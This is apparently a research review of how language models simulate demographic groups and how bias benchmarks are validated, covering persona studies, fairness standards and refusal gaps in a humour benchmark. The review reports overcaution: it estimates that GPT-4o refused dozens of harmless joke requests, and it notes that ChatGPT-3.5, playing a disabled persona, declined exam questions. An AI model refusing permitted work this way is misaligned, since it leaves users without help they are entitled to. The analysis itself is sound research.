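Rennard and Xypolopoulos test whether a model given two identities uses both. For every pair of identities and every question, they check whether the model's error is closer in direction to the sum of the two single-identity errors or to one of those errors alone. Suppose a question has three options. For Black respondents, the model overestimates the first option by 10 percentage points and underestimates the second by 10, an error of (+10, −10, 0). For Republicans, the error is (0, +10, −10). If the model used both identities, its error for Black Republicans would be about the sum, (+10, 0, −10). If the error is instead (+9, −8, −1), it points in almost the same direction as the error for Black respondents, which suggests that the model ignored the party.

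A single identity won 78.4% of the contests for GPT-4o mini, and between 75.3% and 81.2% for the other seven models. These figures are hard to interpret by themselves, because the single-identity side gets two attempts at each contest and random variation between runs can tip a close one. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore built artificial pairs from GPT-4o mini's real errors for single identities, and added noise measured from repeated runs. When the errors truly added up, a single identity still won 40.3% of the time. When the model truly kept only one identity, a single identity won 84.3% of the time. On a scale where 0 means both identities and 1 means one, GPT-4o mini's result is

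$$\frac{78.4 - 40.3}{84.3 - 40.3} = 0.87.$$

With each model's own noise, the eight results range from 0.83 to 0.95.

Much of each error in this contest has nothing to do with identity. The models are wrong about the average American by nearly as much as they are about a pair, so even the error for an unrelated identity points in much the same direction as the pair's error. Adding two errors counts this shared part twice, which distorts the sum. Rennard and Xypolopoulos reran the contest with a correction, and the figures they report bring GPT-4o mini's index down to about 0.80, which is still much closer to one identity than to both.

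A second contest avoids the problem by comparing shifts instead of errors. A shift is the difference between a group's answers and the whole population's, so the test also works on real people. In real groups of at least 100 respondents, the sum of the two separate shifts beat the better single shift in 44.4% of contests. Sampling noise would have limited even perfectly additive opinions to 49.3%. For GPT-4o mini, the sum won 9.3% of contests, compared with an expected 29.7% for a perfectly additive model with the same noise.

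Real opinion is therefore close to additive in this survey. As the shifts accumulate, the answers of people with several identities move away from the average, and the squared distance is 2.5 times as large for three identities as for one. Rennard and Xypolopoulos point out that this result doesn't contradict Crenshaw, because answers to multiple-choice questions can be additive even where experiences of discrimination aren't. Rahul and colleagues tested a separate question, whether a model's treatment of labels is additive.

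Most personas with three identities behaved like one or two of those identities rather than the sum of all three. The full sum won only 8% to 10% of comparisons in the seven models tested. It would have won about 67% in a perfectly additive model.

### Which identity the model drops

A model that could use only one identity from a pair would do best to keep the one that matters more to the question. The models kept that identity in 53% to 58% of pairs, barely more than the 50% to 52% expected by chance. Across the five models with full data, they kept gender 12.5 percentage points more often than people's real answers warranted. They kept race 9.5 points less often and religion 5 points less often, although these two shift real answers the most. The models underused race even in the survey wave about racial issues.

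GPT-4o mini kept the minority identities "Black", "Hispanic", "Asian", "Jewish" and "atheist" about 20 points too rarely, and "White" 16 points too often. A simulated poor Black woman may therefore answer as a poor person or as a woman, with little sign of her race.

Telling GPT-4o mini to combine both identities, or to reason step by step, didn't change its results, and the same instructions made Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly more likely to follow just one identity. Two open models already neglected race and religion before any training to follow instructions, so this bias probably comes from the text they learned from. GPT-5.5 neglected race somewhat less than older models, but Claude Sonnet 5 did not.

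Losing an identity currently reduces accuracy only slightly, because the models are so inaccurate about single identities. For people with two attributes, about 24% of GPT-4o mini's simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match the real distribution. Adding the model's own predictions for the two separate groups raises this figure slightly, to about 25%, while adding the two groups' real answers lowers it to 6%. A researcher who has survey results for Black people and for Republicans is therefore likely to get a better estimate for Black Republicans by adding those results than by asking GPT-4o mini.

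Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found no extra error for rare combinations, such as Republican atheists, once they allowed for the small samples of real people. Liu and colleagues found that models struggle with personas whose views are unusual for their group. The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues scored models against the stance in the prompt rather than against samples of real people.

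All of this evidence comes from Americans who answered closed questions in English between 2017 and 2021. The prompts didn't specify a year, so some of the apparent inaccuracy may be real change in opinion since then. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models in the study, were tested on only two survey waves, one about crime and personal worries and the other about science. The personas were just lists of attributes, and a persona based on a long interview might combine identities better.

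### When personas write freely

Race tends to dominate personas' free-text answers rather than disappear from them. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, such as what their average day is like and which values guide their decisions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while playing people with matching demographics. The prompts gave four levels of detail, from race alone to a full profile with occupation and relationship status, which produced 1,512 personas. Each persona answered all six questions, giving 9,072 generated texts to compare with the 756 human ones.

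The real participants' most characteristic words were "people", "work", "time" and "try", with little difference between racial groups, whereas the personas' words depended heavily on race. "Resilience" was typical of Black personas, "ancestors" of Native American ones and "abuela", Spanish for grandmother, of Hispanic ones. These patterns persisted when the prompt contained the full profile. The personas were also much more cheerful than the participants. On one measure of sentiment, Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and Hispanic participants 0.48. But models write cheerfully about most things, so word choice is better evidence of stereotyping than tone.

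The comparison is somewhat uneven because the models' prompts named a race, while the human participants answered a survey about how individuals express their identities. People told to write "as a Black woman" might also mention race more often. But anyone who uses personas as substitutes for people will write similar prompts, so the mismatch between the models' answers and people's answers matters to them whatever its cause.

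Mentioning heritage is an easy way to show that a self-description fits the prompt, but answering a survey question well requires knowing which way race shifts opinion. This difference may explain why a model would overuse race in self-descriptions and neglect it in surveys. Reacting to a joke is more like writing a self-description, so models in the listener task probably exaggerate race more than they neglect it.

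Wang and colleagues tested whether personas answer more like members of a group or like outsiders imitating them. They collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered as members of each group. In many cases, a model's answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what members of the group wrote. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

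The result varied by group and question. When the question was what it is like to belong to the group, the answers of White personas were closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, those of personas with impaired vision in 18, and those of non-binary personas in 16. On political questions, the problem mostly disappeared for White personas but remained for non-binary personas and those with impaired vision. There was hardly any effect when the task was to label a text, for example as toxic. Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from who names a group in writing, since White people seldom mention being White and text that does mention it is often written by others. Using a typical name instead of a label usually brought the answers of Black personas closer to what Black participants wrote, but a difference remained.

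### Too alike, or too spread out?

The models in that experiment also gave less varied answers than people did, which Wang and colleagues call flattening. For example, non-binary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns, while real non-binary participants described a variety of pronouns and experiences. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't solve this. GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers varied in meaning as much as people's did.

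Later training to follow instructions is a more likely explanation for flattening than the one Wang and colleagues give, which is a training objective that rewards a model for predicting likely text. That objective is probably not the main cause. Cross-entropy, its usual form, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so a model that samples from those probabilities should reproduce much of the variety in its training text. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) measured how widely models spread their probability over five possible ratings, from 0 (all on one rating) to 1 (evenly spread). The average was 0.92 for models without instruction training and 0.27 for models with it.

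Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that simulated answers were more spread out than real ones, the opposite of flattening. This may be because they asked the model to divide 1,000 people among the options, which lets it put some in each. A model that answers as one person, 100 times over, can give its most likely answer every time. In Lutz and colleagues' survey test, which measures the probability of each option directly, Llama 3.3 70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases. The spread of a persona's answers is therefore weak evidence about the group unless several ways of asking produce a similar spread.

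The prompt's format also affects stereotyping. Lutz and colleagues tested nine prompt types on five open models, for 15 combinations of race and gender. They varied how the prompt assigned the role ("You are", "Think of" or a short interview) and how it signalled identity (a plain description, a form-like list or a surname with a title). When an English prompt told OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, the model wrote 98.8% of the self-descriptions in another language. When the same information came as interview answers, it wrote all of them in English.

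Using an interview format and signalling identity through surnames both reduced stereotyped wording, and Lutz and colleagues particularly recommend the interview format. Surnames may help partly because they give the model less information. A model unaffected by the persona would show no stereotypes in a self-description, but it would be useless for predicting a group's opinions. In the survey test, the interview format improved the best model's match with real answers only when the prompt stated the identity outright, with no clear improvement when it used surnames. That model was OLMo 2 7B.

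### A closer check on the listener task

Occhipinti and colleagues provide the closest comparison with a listener's reaction, because one of their tasks is to judge how offensive a comment is. They gave 23 open models texts that people had already rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness on a five-point scale. The 43,402 ratings came from 971 people whose gender, age, race and education were known. Each model judged each text first with no profile, then with instructions to answer as a member of a particular group.

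Their score measures how far ratings would have to move along the scale for the model's distribution to match the group's:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |P_k - Q_k|,$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of the model's and the group's ratings at or below point $k$. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The effect of a profile is the score with it minus the score without it.

With no profile, models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and matched college graduates best. In models without instruction training, adding a profile improved the match for every group. In instruction-trained models, it improved the match on average for White people and men, and worsened it for Black people, Asian people and women. The match worsened most on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about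 30% of the ratings one step further from the truth.

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles help majority groups and hurt minorities. This fits the results for race and gender better than those for education, where profiles helped for people with no more than a high-school education and hurt for people with graduate degrees. Profiles also did not hurt any minority group on politeness. The models underrated politeness without profiles, and adding profiles tended to raise their ratings. This brought the ratings closer to the human ones, whether or not the change reflected the group's own view.

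The change in average ratings separates these effects better than the score does. The table gives the offensiveness figures for instruction-trained models, converted to points on the five-point scale.

| Group | Real difference from the average rater | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |
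| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but the models overstated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, so nearly all of the difference the models predicted for women was false.

If the same holds for jokes, part of the humour benchmark's gap for Black listeners accurately predicts how real listeners would react, but almost none of the gap for women does. This is very uncertain, because the raters read Reddit comments without knowing who had written them or to whom, and the open models in this study are not those that Kim and colleagues tested. A similar check on jokes would be fairly cheap. A few hundred listeners from each group could rate a sample of the jokes under the same conditions as the models.

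### The case for simulated respondents

Several studies have found that simulated answers can be useful. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best known. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 detailed life stories, and its answers came close to those of some American subgroups. Aher and colleagues had GPT models play the participants in classic psychology and economics experiments, and reproduced several well-known effects.

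The more recent *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) supports part of this case. It compared four models' answers with real answers to two surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. When models gave a probability for each option, their overall distributions for the American survey were very close to the real ones, scoring between 0.011 and 0.023 on a scale where 0 is identical and 1 is completely different. That is a good result for someone who wants a rough idea of how a whole population would answer.

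The results were much worse for individuals. Chen and colleagues used real data to make a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among people with similar demographics. The table was right 58.9% of the time on the American survey, and the best model only matched it. On the international survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while models that gave a single answer were right 17% to 25% of the time.

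A model that does worse than a lookup table can still be useful, because the table needs real answers to the same question, while a model can respond to a question nobody has asked before. But doing worse means that the model's knowledge of a group isn't adding to what the demographics already predict, and on a new question there is no table to check the model's answers against.

The simulated answers also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. This case is extreme; the typical excess on the American survey was between 3 and 10 percentage points. Flattening can cause this exaggeration, although Chen and colleagues present the two as opposites. If a survey has equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and 55% of the liberals and 45% of the conservatives answer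 "yes" to a question, politics explains only 1% of the variation. A model that always gives a group's most common answer will have every liberal say "yes" and every conservative say "no", so politics will explain all of the variation in the simulated answers.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with 1,000 people from the World Values Survey. Adding a demographic profile improved five of seven models. The correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and each person's own rose from 0.584 to 0.613, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 0.336 to 0.605. However, for 81% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer than the person's own to the centre of that person's demographic group. With another real person from the same group in place of GPT-5.1, the figure was about 50%.

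Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but it is also good forecasting, because anyone who knows only a person's demographics will make the smallest errors by guessing near the group's centre. It becomes a problem when researchers treat 1,000 such guesses as answers from 1,000 people. Replacing the profile with a conversation that revealed the same facts moved GPT-5.1's answers away from the group's centre, cutting its figure to 32%, but their correlation with people's real answers also fell, to between 0.54 and 0.57.

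Taday Morocho and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding eight attributes when they tested two small models. On 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey, the attributes changed Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 37.0% to 36.6% and Qwen3 4B's from 39.1% to 39.8%. Random guessing would score about 27%. The largest changes tended to be in small subgroups, one with only four people, so many of those changes may be noise.

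Simulation therefore reproduces a population's overall answers better than the differences between its groups. Identity-conditioned benchmarks depend on those differences, so a good match on the overall answers is only weak evidence that simulation is valid for a listener task.

### What published studies report

A reader can only check whether personas resemble a group if the researchers name the group. In their review of 63 persona studies from leading AI conferences, Batzner and colleagues found that 27, or 43%, aimed at an undifferentiated "general population". Only five named a geographic population, such as people in the United States. Gender was the most common attribute, in 25 studies, while disability appeared in five and sexual orientation in three. They propose a checklist with six parts:

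| Part | What researchers should report | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The task and where people would use the system | 16% of studies were about a specific domain, such as health care |
| Population | Whom the personas represent, and by which attributes | 43% aimed at a general population |
| Data source | Where the personas came from | 33% reused an existing dataset unchanged |
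| Ecological validity | Whether the personas match the population, and the prompts match real use | 65% didn't discuss representativeness, and 60% used artificial interactions |
| Reproducibility | The code and the complete set of personas | 70% linked to a code repository, but some of these had only sample personas |
| Generalisability | Comparisons with other methods and groups, funding, limitations and the researchers' own backgrounds | No study had a statement about the researchers' backgrounds |

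The review covers papers with "persona" in the title or abstract, so it misses much of social science and work that uses other terms. Many of the studies were about personalisation or consistent dialogue, and only 18% were mainly about bias. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to identity-conditioned benchmarks.

A study could also meet every item on the checklist even if its personas answer nothing like the people they represent. Drawing attributes from a census makes the mix of personas realistic, but doesn't show whether they answer as real people would. Researchers who claim to know how a group would react also need to report how the personas' answers compare with those of real members of that group on the same task.

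### Speaking for a group

Even an accurate simulation would raise an ethical objection. Wang and colleagues place such simulations in a long history of outsiders speaking for people who could have spoken for themselves. For example, researchers have blindfolded sighted people to study blindness, although someone newly blindfolded doesn't live as a blind person does. Relatives and carers who speak for autistic people have often asked for medical treatment, while many autistic people would rather have accommodations and less stigma.

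This objection is partly about accuracy, which better models could fix, and partly about who takes part. When a group is surveyed, its members can surprise the researchers, object to the question or refuse to answer. A simulation takes away that influence, even if it predicts the group's answers perfectly. Wang and colleagues consider the problem most serious for questions such as what it is like to be a woman, where the speaker's identity gives the answer its authority. They think it is less serious for labelling text, and least serious when personas only add variety.

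The main defence of synthetic personas is that recruiting people can be expensive or harmful. A study of disparaging jokes, for example, would ask disabled or gay people to read hundreds of insults about themselves. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be justified in such cases, or in a pilot before a study with real participants.

This reply is strongest when the material is distressing and the model only reduces the number of people who have to see it. Researchers could use personas to choose 30 jokes from a thousand, then show those 30 to paid volunteers who know what to expect. The reply is weaker when a group is merely small or hard to reach, because such groups have the least data for checking a simulation and often require a model to combine several identities. Pooling several years of survey data, or adding up the known differences between larger groups, is usually a better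 way to learn about them. Members of these groups can also judge for themselves whether taking part would harm them, and researchers can only find out by asking.

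## What would show that the score measures bias?

A gap between a model's predictions for privileged and marginalised listeners counts as bias only under some standard of fair treatment, so a designer has to choose a standard before any other evidence about the score can help. Even if researchers collected reactions from real listeners and the model's predictions matched them exactly, the gap would remain, and people would still disagree about whether to call it bias.

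### Two standards of fair treatment

One standard is equal treatment, which means a decision should be the same whatever group a person belongs to. American legal scholars call this view anti-classification, because its supporters object to sorting people by race or sex at all. They call a rival view anti-subordination, because its supporters object to practices that hold a group down. On this view, because groups hold unequal social positions, treating everyone identically can keep a group at the bottom, so some differences in treatment are fair.

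The two views conflict over university admissions. A policy that gives extra weight to Black applicants classifies people by race, which anti-classification rules out. Anti-subordination permits the policy if it reduces a long-standing disadvantage. When the US Supreme Court ruled against such policies at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, the majority argued mostly from anti-classification and the dissenters mostly from anti-subordination.

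Under equal treatment, nobody has to rank groups, and no individual is disadvantaged because of their group's average position. But equal treatment ignores that the same act can harm one person more than another. Anti-subordination takes that into account, although someone has to decide which groups are subordinate, and where. Designers who sort groups into pools have found this difficult.

Truong and colleagues provide a way to write a standard down precisely. They adapt a principle from political philosophy called fair equality of chances. A designer has to name the harm or benefit $b$, the morally arbitrary factors $s$, which should make no difference, and the morally decisive factors $d$, which may. The system is fair if the distribution of $b$ depends only on $d$:

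$$F(b \mid s, d) = F(b \mid s', d)$$

for any two values $s$ and $s'$. For the question about weight loss, $b$ is being told to see a doctor, $s$ is race and $d$ is the symptoms.

A designer who uses the formula has to choose between the two standards. Truong and colleagues applied it to three published metrics for stereotyping and found that all three rely on the unstated assumption that there are no morally decisive factors. One metric compares the tone of sentences about people in different occupations, such as bakers and accountants. It counts any difference as unfair, although a person's job might be a good reason to write about them differently.

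### The same joke, told up and down

Writers on comedy distinguish "punching up", or joking about people with more power, from "punching down", or joking about people with less. Kim and colleagues found that models refuse jokes that punch down much more often. Averaged over four of their five models (all except Grok), the refusal rate was 71% for Americans joking about Chinese people and 41% for Chinese people joking about Americans. It was 47% for lawyers joking about janitors and 20% for janitors joking about lawyers.

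Under equal treatment, the wording of the request belongs in $d$ and who is joking about whom belongs in $s$, so the 27-point gap in refusal rates between lawyers and janitors is bias. Under anti-subordination, the difference in power belongs in $d$, because a cruel joke about janitors adds to the contempt they already face. Jokes in the two directions are then different cases, so the formula doesn't require equal refusal rates, and perhaps a fair model should show a 27-point gap.

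A gap of zero is just as ambiguous. Imagine three models that receive only cruel requests:

| Model | Refuses jokes told down | Refuses jokes told up | Gap | Equal treatment | Anti-subordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 0 | passes | fails |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | passes | probably passes |
| C | 90% | 10% | 80 | fails | passes |

Model A passes the first standard because its jokes are equally cruel to everyone, but it fails the second because it readily writes jokes that demean low-status groups. Model B is harder to judge, since someone who values satire of the powerful might object to its refusals. The gap counts against Model C only if the reader already accepts equal treatment as the standard.

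Kim and colleagues object to both lenient and strict treatment based on identity. Describing the speaker as blind lowered refusals by 15.6 points on average, and describing the speaker as a janitor lowered them by 15.4. Kim and colleagues argue that this leniency portrays those groups as weak, and that stricter treatment of privileged speakers wrongly infers their intentions from their identity. The argument about leniency is a useful warning for supporters of anti-subordination, because treatment meant to help a group can also patronise it.

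A related idea is *difference awareness*, the ability to treat groups differently where the context calls for it. Kim and colleagues cite *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that fair treatment often isn't uniform. Some cases have nothing to do with power. In the United States, for example, men have to register for a possible military draft and women don't. A model that gives an 18-year-old man and an 18-year-old woman the same answer about registering is wrong about one of them, but a benchmark that scored every difference as bias would count its answers as unbiased. Testing for difference awareness takes one set of questions where the answers should differ, to catch models that ignore identity, and another where they shouldn't, to catch models that react to every identity label.

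### What the humour benchmark asks of a model

Kim and colleagues define fair behaviour differently for different tasks. When asked to write jokes, a fair model should refuse malicious requests and accept harmless ones, whoever the target is. When judging a speaker's intent or reacting as a listener, it should answer "uncertain" if it has little to go on. They say identical treatment is not the goal in these two tasks, because the same words mean different things depending on who says them to whom. These goals are sensible, but the published metrics don't measure whether models meet them.

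The refusal gap pools malicious and harmless requests, but GPT-4o's results can be partly separated. When White speakers joked about Black people, 62.7% of GPT-4o's refusals were outright, compared with 25.0% when Black speakers joked about White people. These percentages and the published gap of 43.8 points are consistent with GPT-4o refusing 75 of 80 requests from White speakers and 40 of 80 from Black speakers. If so, it refused at least 35 harmless requests from White speakers, because only 40 of the 80 were malicious. A model that met the target would refuse exactly 40 in each direction. GPT-4o refused the right number for Black speakers, though not necessarily the right 40 requests. Its main fault here is therefore excessive caution when White speakers joke about Black people, which the gap alone does not show.

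In the intent task, a score of zero means identical treatment, which Kim and colleagues say is not their goal. Reporting how often each model chose "uncertain" would be closer to what they want. The metric fits better for jokes about a group to which neither the speaker nor the listener belongs. Kim and colleagues think their identities should have no influence in these cases, so any difference counts as a failure. This view is also open to dispute, given their premise that meaning depends on who is speaking.

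Many other benchmarks also lack an agreed definition of what they measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The reviewers found that 78.2% defined what they measured, but considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Any definition of a concept such as fairness will be contested, but stating one is much better than leaving readers to guess.

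Just over half of the benchmarks in the review (53.4%) came with some evidence of construct validity. That figure covers only what papers report, and a test can be valid even if its authors never argued the point, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude from the review that many benchmarks are "largely useless". The review's percentages are also approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper had an average agreement of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

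### Does the score survive rewording?

Once the standard is settled, an easy next step is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with each of 200 statements expressing stereotypes, and put the question in five equivalent ways. The answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs.

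Some of those changes were probably run-to-run variation, so Gan and colleagues also compared three wordings with three identical calls on the same 320 combinations. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and 6.3% with identical ones. Wording does affect the answers, but run-to-run variation accounts for more than half of the instability in this comparison, even with the models set to vary as little as possible.

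Across the five wordings, each model's overall rate of agreement with stereotypes varied by 5 to 14 percentage points. The ranking of the models changed less. Four of the wordings each gave almost the same ranking as all five combined, while the fifth reversed the order of four of the 28 pairs of models. A claim that one model agrees with stereotypes more often than another is therefore safer than a claim about how often either does.

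These figures can't be carried over directly to an identity swap, where both groups get the same wording. If a new wording raises the refusal rate by ten points for both groups, the gap between them stays the same. What matters is whether the gap itself moves. With $W$ wordings, a gap $g_w$ under each, and a standard deviation $s_g$ among those gaps, a designer can report

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W} g_w, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s_g}{\sqrt{W}}.$$

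If the gap has a standard deviation of 5 points across wordings, a study with a single wording has a standard error of 5 points, and a study with 20 wordings has a standard error of about 1.1. Rewording can also reverse the gap, as happened when Rahul and colleagues reworded their prompts about queer transgender personas.

An audit can cover many prompts without collecting more responses. Gan and colleagues simulated audits that each used 200 responses per model, and compared the results with the average over 360 prompts. Audits that used only one prompt were off by 10.6 points on average, while those that drew their responses at random from all the prompts and statements were off by 1.9. This gap is partly built into the comparison, since a broad sample of the 360 prompts is bound to come close to their average. Those prompts also may not resemble what users write. Even so, 200 responses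 are more useful when they are spread over many prompts.

By this measure, the humour benchmark's refusal task is well designed because it uses 80 templates. The intent task is weaker because Kim and colleagues worded the question in only one way, although they shuffled the answer options, ran each combination three times and varied the word for "uncertain".

A designer also needs to report how uncertain the score is, so that readers can tell whether a three-point gap could be noise. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

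### Do tests of the same concept agree?

A score can be stable and still measure something other than bias. Social scientists check for this by comparing tests. Results from tests of the same concept should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with results from tests of other concepts (discriminant validity).

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made this comparison with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that had formatting problems or barely separated the models, then measured how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models. Tests of reasoning or knowledge agreed well with each other, but tests of bias often did not, and some pairs had correlations around zero or below.

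Desai and colleagues also found that tests with the same design ranked models more similarly than tests about the same group of people. A model's score on BBQ's gender questions predicts its score on BBQ's race questions better than it predicts its score on another benchmark's gender questions. If gender bias were a single property of a model, the two gender tests should rank models more similarly than the gender and race tests from the same benchmark.

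BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at detecting missing information. BBQ's separate bias score is designed to distinguish these. But Desai and colleagues note that accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. A higher accuracy score may therefore show only that the model reasons better.

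DecodingTrust-Fair also shows how the choice of standard affects what a test measures. It gives a model a list of facts about a person, including race, sex, age and education, and asks whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The score is the difference between groups in how often the model predicts a high income, and a smaller difference counts as fairer. Models that did well on tests of knowledge tended to do worse on this one. Desai and colleagues suggest that if a model knows about real income inequality, its predictions will differ more between groups. Such a model may meet a standard of accuracy even though it fails one that requires equal predictions across groups.

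Weak agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are bad, because, as Desai and colleagues point out, bias may have several parts that have little to do with each other. A test of salary advice and a test of jokes could rank models differently and both be right, in which case the mistake is to call both results "bias" without saying which kind. Two tests with the same flaw can also agree strongly, so strong agreement doesn't prove that they measure bias.

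The humour benchmark allows a small check of this sort because the same models did several tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the smallest refusal gap of the five models for White and Black people, at 16.3 points, compared with 25.0 to 43.8 for the others. On the intent task, with jokes that target no group, it had the largest gap for the same pair, at 0.47, compared with 0.13 to 0.34. The same model therefore appears least biased about race on one task and most biased on the other. Five models are too few to estimate a correlation, but this disagreement is reason enough not to combine the tasks into one score.

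### Does the result depend on the task?

Those two tasks differ in content as well as form. Gan and colleagues held the content fixed by turning the same 200 statements into four kinds of task, three of them modelled on the benchmarks BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Nine of the 28 pairs of models swapped places in the ranking at least once across the tasks. Some of these pairs were nearly tied, but in five the reversal was too large to be explained by the choice of statements. Human reviewers found serious faults in 17 of the 200 rewritten items they checked, but all nine reversals remained when those items were left out.

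Research on personas and exam questions shows how much results can change with the task. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT-3.5 with 19 personas on questions from 24 datasets, covering subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. The model scored 33% lower on average as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied person. In 58% of its errors with the disabled persona, it declined to answer, often writing that a disabled person could not do the calculation. Its accuracy on college chemistry was 69% lower as a religious person than with a persona described only as "human". GPT-4-Turbo did better, but 42% of the personas still lowered its score on at least one dataset. These models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

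A year later, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found almost nothing of the kind. They gave four models questions from 18 subjects in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam that had also supplied some of the earlier questions. The personas varied by sex, ethnicity or type of migrant. Of 720 comparisons between personas, five were statistically significant, and two remained so after correcting for the number of tests.

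The same models did show differences between personas when the user named a job in Denver and asked what salary to request. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were significant. Models often suggested less to women than to men, and less to refugees than to expatriates. Sorokovikova and colleagues conclude that pay advice is a better measure of bias than an exam.

These results do not show that models stopped stereotyping on exams but continued elsewhere, because too much else changed between the studies. One of the three instructions in the 2024 study told the model that its responses should mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which invites it to act out a stereotype. The 2025 prompt only assigned the persona, for example with "You are a female", and asked for a single letter, which left no room to decline in words. The 2025 personas also left out disability and religion, where the earlier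 drops were largest.

The identity also moves from the model in the exam to the user in the request for advice. A third experiment in the 2025 study kept the exam questions but gave the identity to the user, who asked whether an answer was correct. Wherever results differed significantly by the user's sex, the models accepted the woman's answer more often, including when it was wrong. Moving the identity to the user was therefore enough to produce a consistent difference on the same questions.

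The counts of significant results also depend on how sensitive each test is. Each exam comparison used 100 questions, asked once. If two personas are both right or both wrong on 90 questions and only one is right on each of the other ten, the result is significant only if the same persona is right on at least nine of those ten, a difference of eight points in accuracy. The pay comparisons used 30 answers per persona. If a model's suggestions hardly vary from run to run, a difference of a few hundred dollars can be significant. Finding 111 significant results in one test and five in the other is therefore weak evidence about how much more biased the models are in one task. The size of each pay difference in dollars, with a confidence interval, would be more useful.

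A difference between labels is not necessarily unfair. "Expatriate" suggests a professional recruited from abroad, while "refugee" suggests someone whose career has been interrupted, so an adviser might infer different work experience from the labels. The migrant labels may therefore carry information about what Truong and colleagues call a morally decisive factor. This is much harder to say of "male" and "female" for the same job at the same level, so the pay gap by sex is better evidence of bias.

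### What a human check of a judge can show

Designers increasingly use an LLM judge to score free-text replies. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used one for at least part of the scoring. Designers usually defend the judge by showing that its scores match people's, but what this proves depends on what the people were asked.

For the refusal task, Kim and colleagues had one annotator classify 1,540 replies, and the annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 96.9%. A second model, Llama 3 70B, scored all 61,600 replies again and found the same direction of bias in 42 of the 44 pairs of identities. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can recognise a refusal. If GPT-4o misclassifies 3.1% of replies in each direction, the gap can be wrong by at most about 6 points, and only if all the errors push it the same way. Errors of that size could not explain the 32.7-point gap between White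 and Black people, but they could explain the 3.5-point gap between Christians and atheists, which was 1.0 points when Llama scored the replies.

Agreement between annotators and judges about what counts as a refusal shows that the label "refusal" is accurate, but it can't show that a gap in refusals measures bias, because that depends on the standard of fair treatment.

Gan and colleagues checked this more closely by having models give both a forced choice and an explanation. Three LLM judges decided whether each explanation endorsed the stereotype. The choice and the explanation conflicted in 34.2% of 7,959 responses. In nearly all of these, the model picked the stereotyped option and then wrote an explanation that didn't endorse it. The average model looked biased 61% of the time based on its choices, but 33% based on its explanations.

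Human coders agreed with the judges on about 76% of explanations in a small sample that Gan and colleagues had deliberately filled with hard cases. When the three judges were unanimous, agreement rose to 91%. But even perfect coding would not show which of the two figures is the rate of bias. A model forced to choose between two bad options may pick one without believing it, and its explanation may not be sincere either. Gan and colleagues report both figures and treat neither as the truth, which is the right approach when a task forces an answer.

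Sharing an LLM judge can also make tests of different concepts rank models similarly. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal to find what predicts whether two of them rank models similarly. When they divided the benchmarks into those with an LLM judge and those without, sharing a judge was a strong predictor, and sharing a concept had no positive effect. Agreement between two bias tests is therefore better evidence that they measure bias if they use different scoring methods.

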